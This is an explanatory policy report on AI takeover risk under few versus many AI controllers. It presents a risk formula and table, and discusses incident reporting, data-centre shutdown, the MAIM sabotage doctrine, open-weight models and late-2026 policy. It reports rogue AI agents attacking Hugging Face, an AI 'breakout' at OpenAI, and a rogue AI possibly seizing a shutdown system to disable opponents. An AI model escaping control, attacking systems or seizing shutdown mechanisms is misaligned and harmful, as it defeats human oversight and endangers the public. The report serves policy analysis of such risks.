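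### Five controllers against a thousand

Suppose all controllers are the same size and each has a failure rate *p* of 0.001 per year. Write *u* for the chance that the others fail to contain a given rogue AI. If the failures are independent and each rogue AI acts alone, the yearly chance of takeover with *n* controllers is:

1 − (1 − p × u)^n

The result depends on how *u* changes with the number of controllers:

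| Assumption about *u* | *u* with 5 controllers | Takeover risk per year | *u* with 1,000 controllers | Takeover risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for any number | 10% | 0.05% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Equal to the rogue AI's share of total strength | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Equal to the square of that share | 4% | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

In the first row, extra controllers add failures without adding protection, so a thousand are about 190 times as dangerous as five. The second row follows the strategy-stealing argument, in which a rogue AI's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A thousand controllers have 200 times as many failures as five, but each failure is 1/200 as likely to end in takeover, so the number of controllers doesn't change the risk. In the third row, protection grows faster than the number of failures, and a thousand controllers carry 1/200 of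 the risk of five.

The first row is closest to the truth if attack is so much easier than defence that even 999 defenders can't stop a rogue AI, or if the defenders can't work together. The third row is closer if a rogue AI has to disable every rival at once, which is far harder with 999 rivals than with four.

Stricter standards could change the comparison. If close supervision cut the five controllers' failure rate to a tenth, their risk in the second row would fall to 0.01% per year, compared with 0.1% for the thousand. But if concentrating AI added a 0.1% yearly chance of a coup, the five would be slightly worse overall. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, so the formula can't settle the argument. It does show that expecting more failures among a thousand controllers isn't enough reason to favour having few.

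Because real controllers are unequal, limiting AI to the five leading developers would prevent most failures but not the most dangerous ones, which would happen at those five. Those failures would be as likely as before unless supervision also improved.

A few controllers can also serve many users if the models run on their developers' machines. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has exclusive access. Sharing access protects less against a coup than having separate controllers would, because the developer can cut the other groups off when they most need the AI.

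### Responding after a failure

Better containment would reduce the risk however many controllers there are. It starts with finding out that something has gone wrong. Britain's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations such as hospitals, power companies and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The United States has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Fast reporting would have helped in 2026, when months passed between some break-ins and their disclosure. But a company may hesitate to report an incident that would embarrass it.

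Controllers could also share records of attacks, so that each can look for the same signs. Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits. In Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that identifying them this way will get harder if everyone uses AI agents with the same tactics. Several controllers might then see parts of one attack without knowing that the same AI was behind them.

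Limits on access can hinder this work. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to investigate it, but OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked them. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Once defenders know where a rogue AI is running, they need to be able to turn off the hardware. Governments could agree in advance who may order a data centre to shut down, and require its owner to practise doing it. Chips that report their location would help defenders find copies running elsewhere. But an emergency shutdown could also switch off hospitals' computer systems and the AIs defending against the rogue one. Anyone who controlled the shutdown system, including a rogue AI that had seized it, could use it to disable their opponents.

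### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more aggressive approach, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could use spies or cyberattacks first and, if those failed, fire missiles at data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would try to race ahead.

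They think countries are already roughly in this position, but want to make it more stable. Countries could build data centres far from cities, agree which projects are too dangerous, and use AI to help inspect each other's sites. The plan also relies on keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. It assumes there are only a few leading controllers, because no country could watch and threaten a thousand.

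Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that the threat would work:

- **Detection:** a country might not recognise that a rival was close to superintelligence, especially if the rival hid its data centres.
- **Credibility:** North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly expected that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A country might gamble in the same way on AI.
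- **Escalation:** missile strikes on many data centres would probably start a full-scale war, perhaps a nuclear one.
- **Delay:** the plan's supporters expect sabotage to cost a project months, which may not be enough to matter. Sabotage may also get harder as AIs take over more of the work and check it for errors.

Deterrence also works only on people who know they are taking a risk. It might stop a government from starting a reckless project, but not a company from losing control of an AI it believes is safe. Sabotage could still help after such a failure if the AI was in a known data centre. If the AI had escaped, there might be no single target to attack.

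### Open-weight models

Any limit on the number of controllers fails once somebody releases the weights of an equally capable model. The leading companies' products are generally only a few months ahead of open-weight models, according to Defense One. A limit of five developers might therefore restrict a dangerous new ability to those developers for only a few months before anyone could download a model that had it.

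Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI expects this to happen with the abilities that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. He thinks criminals will run a model that capable without safeguards and tell it to make money by any means necessary. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, pointed out in August 2026 that a developer can't force users of an open-weight model to keep protections like the instructions and software that make such attacks rarer in ChatGPT, but he added that open models had not yet shown any tendency to deceive people.

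A delay of a few months still has some value, because defenders could use the strongest AIs to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good AIs. Controls on chips could also limit how many people run the largest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware, but not how many run small models that fit on one chip.

A lasting limit on the number of controllers would require every country with capable developers to restrict releases, and governments don't trust each other's motives. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (The Star, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI.

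### Policy in late 2026

No major policy announced by early December 2026 would create the kind of international body that Bengio proposed. In September, all G20 members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones for AI, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

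Britain wants to go further when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- People can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

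The first three would make failures less likely or easier to contain without limiting the number of controllers. The compact is still a proposal, and G20 members that have just agreed to be cautious about new regulators may resist strong checks.

Some AI companies have started giving outside evaluators access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Those evaluators have since started work. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. Such evaluators might notice a loss of control that a company had missed or preferred not to report. But these arrangements are voluntary and cover only a few leading developers, so they would not help with a failure at a minor controller.

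Some companies have also slowed parts of their work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

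The effect on dangerous capabilities may be much smaller, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if developers followed such a rule throughout AI's takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

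Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could reduce it greatly. He also thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
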